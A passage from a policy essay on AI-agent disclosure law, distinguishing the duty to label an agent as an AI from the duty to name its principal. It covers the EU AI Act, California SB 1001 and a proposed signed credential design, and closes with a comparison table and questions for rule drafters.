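The principal also will not always be the person a recipient needs to reach. A travel firm's booking agent would name the customer as its principal, but if it sent a hotel fifty emails, the hotel would need the firm to stop it. Tenner's email to Schneier would have satisfied the text of Article 50(1) but not paragraph 31.

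### What the confusion costs

Confusing the duties can leave people thinking they have accountability when they only have a label. A company might require every agent on its website to "identify itself", accept "I'm an AI assistant" as compliance, and find after a fraud that it has nobody to pursue. Lemke and Böswald describe a related problem with content labels, where a harmless picture and a misleading deepfake get the same label. Chan adds that people might distrust accurate content from a reliable source because it carries an AI mark.

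Treating the two duties as one can also make a modest label seem more threatening than it is. In 2018, some of the fear about SB 1001 was that people would have to reveal their names, although the bill required only a label. The fear had some basis in how prosecutors might enforce the law, but lawmakers could have dealt with that through safeguards on investigations. Paragraph 31 could provoke the same reaction. A privacy group that would accept "I'm an AI" now has a good reason to oppose the Commission's guidance on agents, and providers who think one sentence of the guidance exceeds the law may take the rest less seriously.

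Finally, organisations may collect names when they need only an AI label. A project like matplotlib, which reserves some tasks for people, needs to know only whether a contributor is an AI. If it demanded verified identities from everyone, it would shut out pseudonymous contributors and still not know who had written the code, because a verified person can submit an agent's work as their own.

### The case for joining them on purpose

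A single credential can still carry both facts, provided that it doesn't show both to everyone. Chan sketches part of such a design, in which a provider marks an agent's actions with its own identifier and a pseudonymous tag for the user. A platform that detected a breach of its rules could report the identifier and tag to the provider, which could then stop the user.

An AI agent selling second-hand phones on a marketplace could carry a credential that identifies it as an AI, names the company that provides it, and includes a tag for its user. The buyer would see a plain notice that the seller is using an AI, along with the trader's name if the seller is a business. The marketplace would see the tag and could use it to recognise the same user later. The provider could match the tag to an account, and a court could order the provider to reveal the account holder's name. A private seller's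 name would stay hidden from buyers unless there was a reason to reveal it.

Because the provider signs the whole credential, a fraudster can't easily combine an honest agent's AI label with a tag copied from someone else, which is an advantage over two separate systems. Some principals will also want to be named. Chan would trust a video call from an AI agent more after verifying that a known contact controlled it, and a signed credential could make that check possible.

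It would also make it easier for people to demand proof. Chan compares agents' marks to websites' security certificates. After the service Let's Encrypt made certificates easier to get, browsers could make secure connections the default. If signed marks became as common, a phone could reject calls without one.

Anyone who removes a joint credential deletes both the AI label and the means of tracing the user, and Chan concedes that removing this kind of metadata is extremely easy. A lasting tag also lets a platform follow one person's activity, and an agent that a hobbyist runs on an open-weight model may have no provider to sign for it. The notice to the person in the conversation should therefore work without the credential, as a sentence the agent speaks or writes.

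The law can let one notice meet two duties without merging them. In another footnote to the guidelines, the Commission says that the notice under Article 50 and a separate notice about decisions by high-risk AI systems concern different information, but that companies can combine them in one notification. The searchable licence that Boden and colleagues considered for robots would also have served two separate principles.

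### Questions for any proposed rule

Most of the rules in this area differ in whether an agent can comply by saying only "I'm an AI" and whether it can comply by giving a name without mentioning that it is an AI.

| Rule | Is "I'm an AI" enough? | Is a name enough? | Whose name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Yes | No | Nobody's |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) as written | Yes | No | Nobody's |
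| Paragraph 31 of the EU guidelines | No | No | The principal's |
| US rule on artificial-voice calls | No | Yes | Whoever is responsible for the call |
| EU political advertising regulation | No | Yes | The sponsor's |
| California AB 1950 (2018 bill) | No | No | A natural person linked to the account |

If a rule requires a name, its drafters should also be able to answer these questions:

1. **Who can see the name, and when?** Under paragraph 31, it is whoever the agent contacts, apparently from the start.
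2. **What can that person do with the name that they couldn't do with a label or an unnamed identifier?** A landlord can't do much with Marta's name before a viewing, but a buyer with a faulty phone can use the trader's name to get a refund.
3. **Who checks that the name is true?** Paragraph 31 gives nobody this job.
4. **Can someone withhold the name and still give the AI notice?** If not, people with a good reason for anonymity may hide the AI as well.
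5. **Which binding law creates each duty, and for whom?** For the AI notice, the answer is Article 50(1), which binds providers. For the principal's name, it depends on what the agent is doing, and for Marta's emails there may be no such law.
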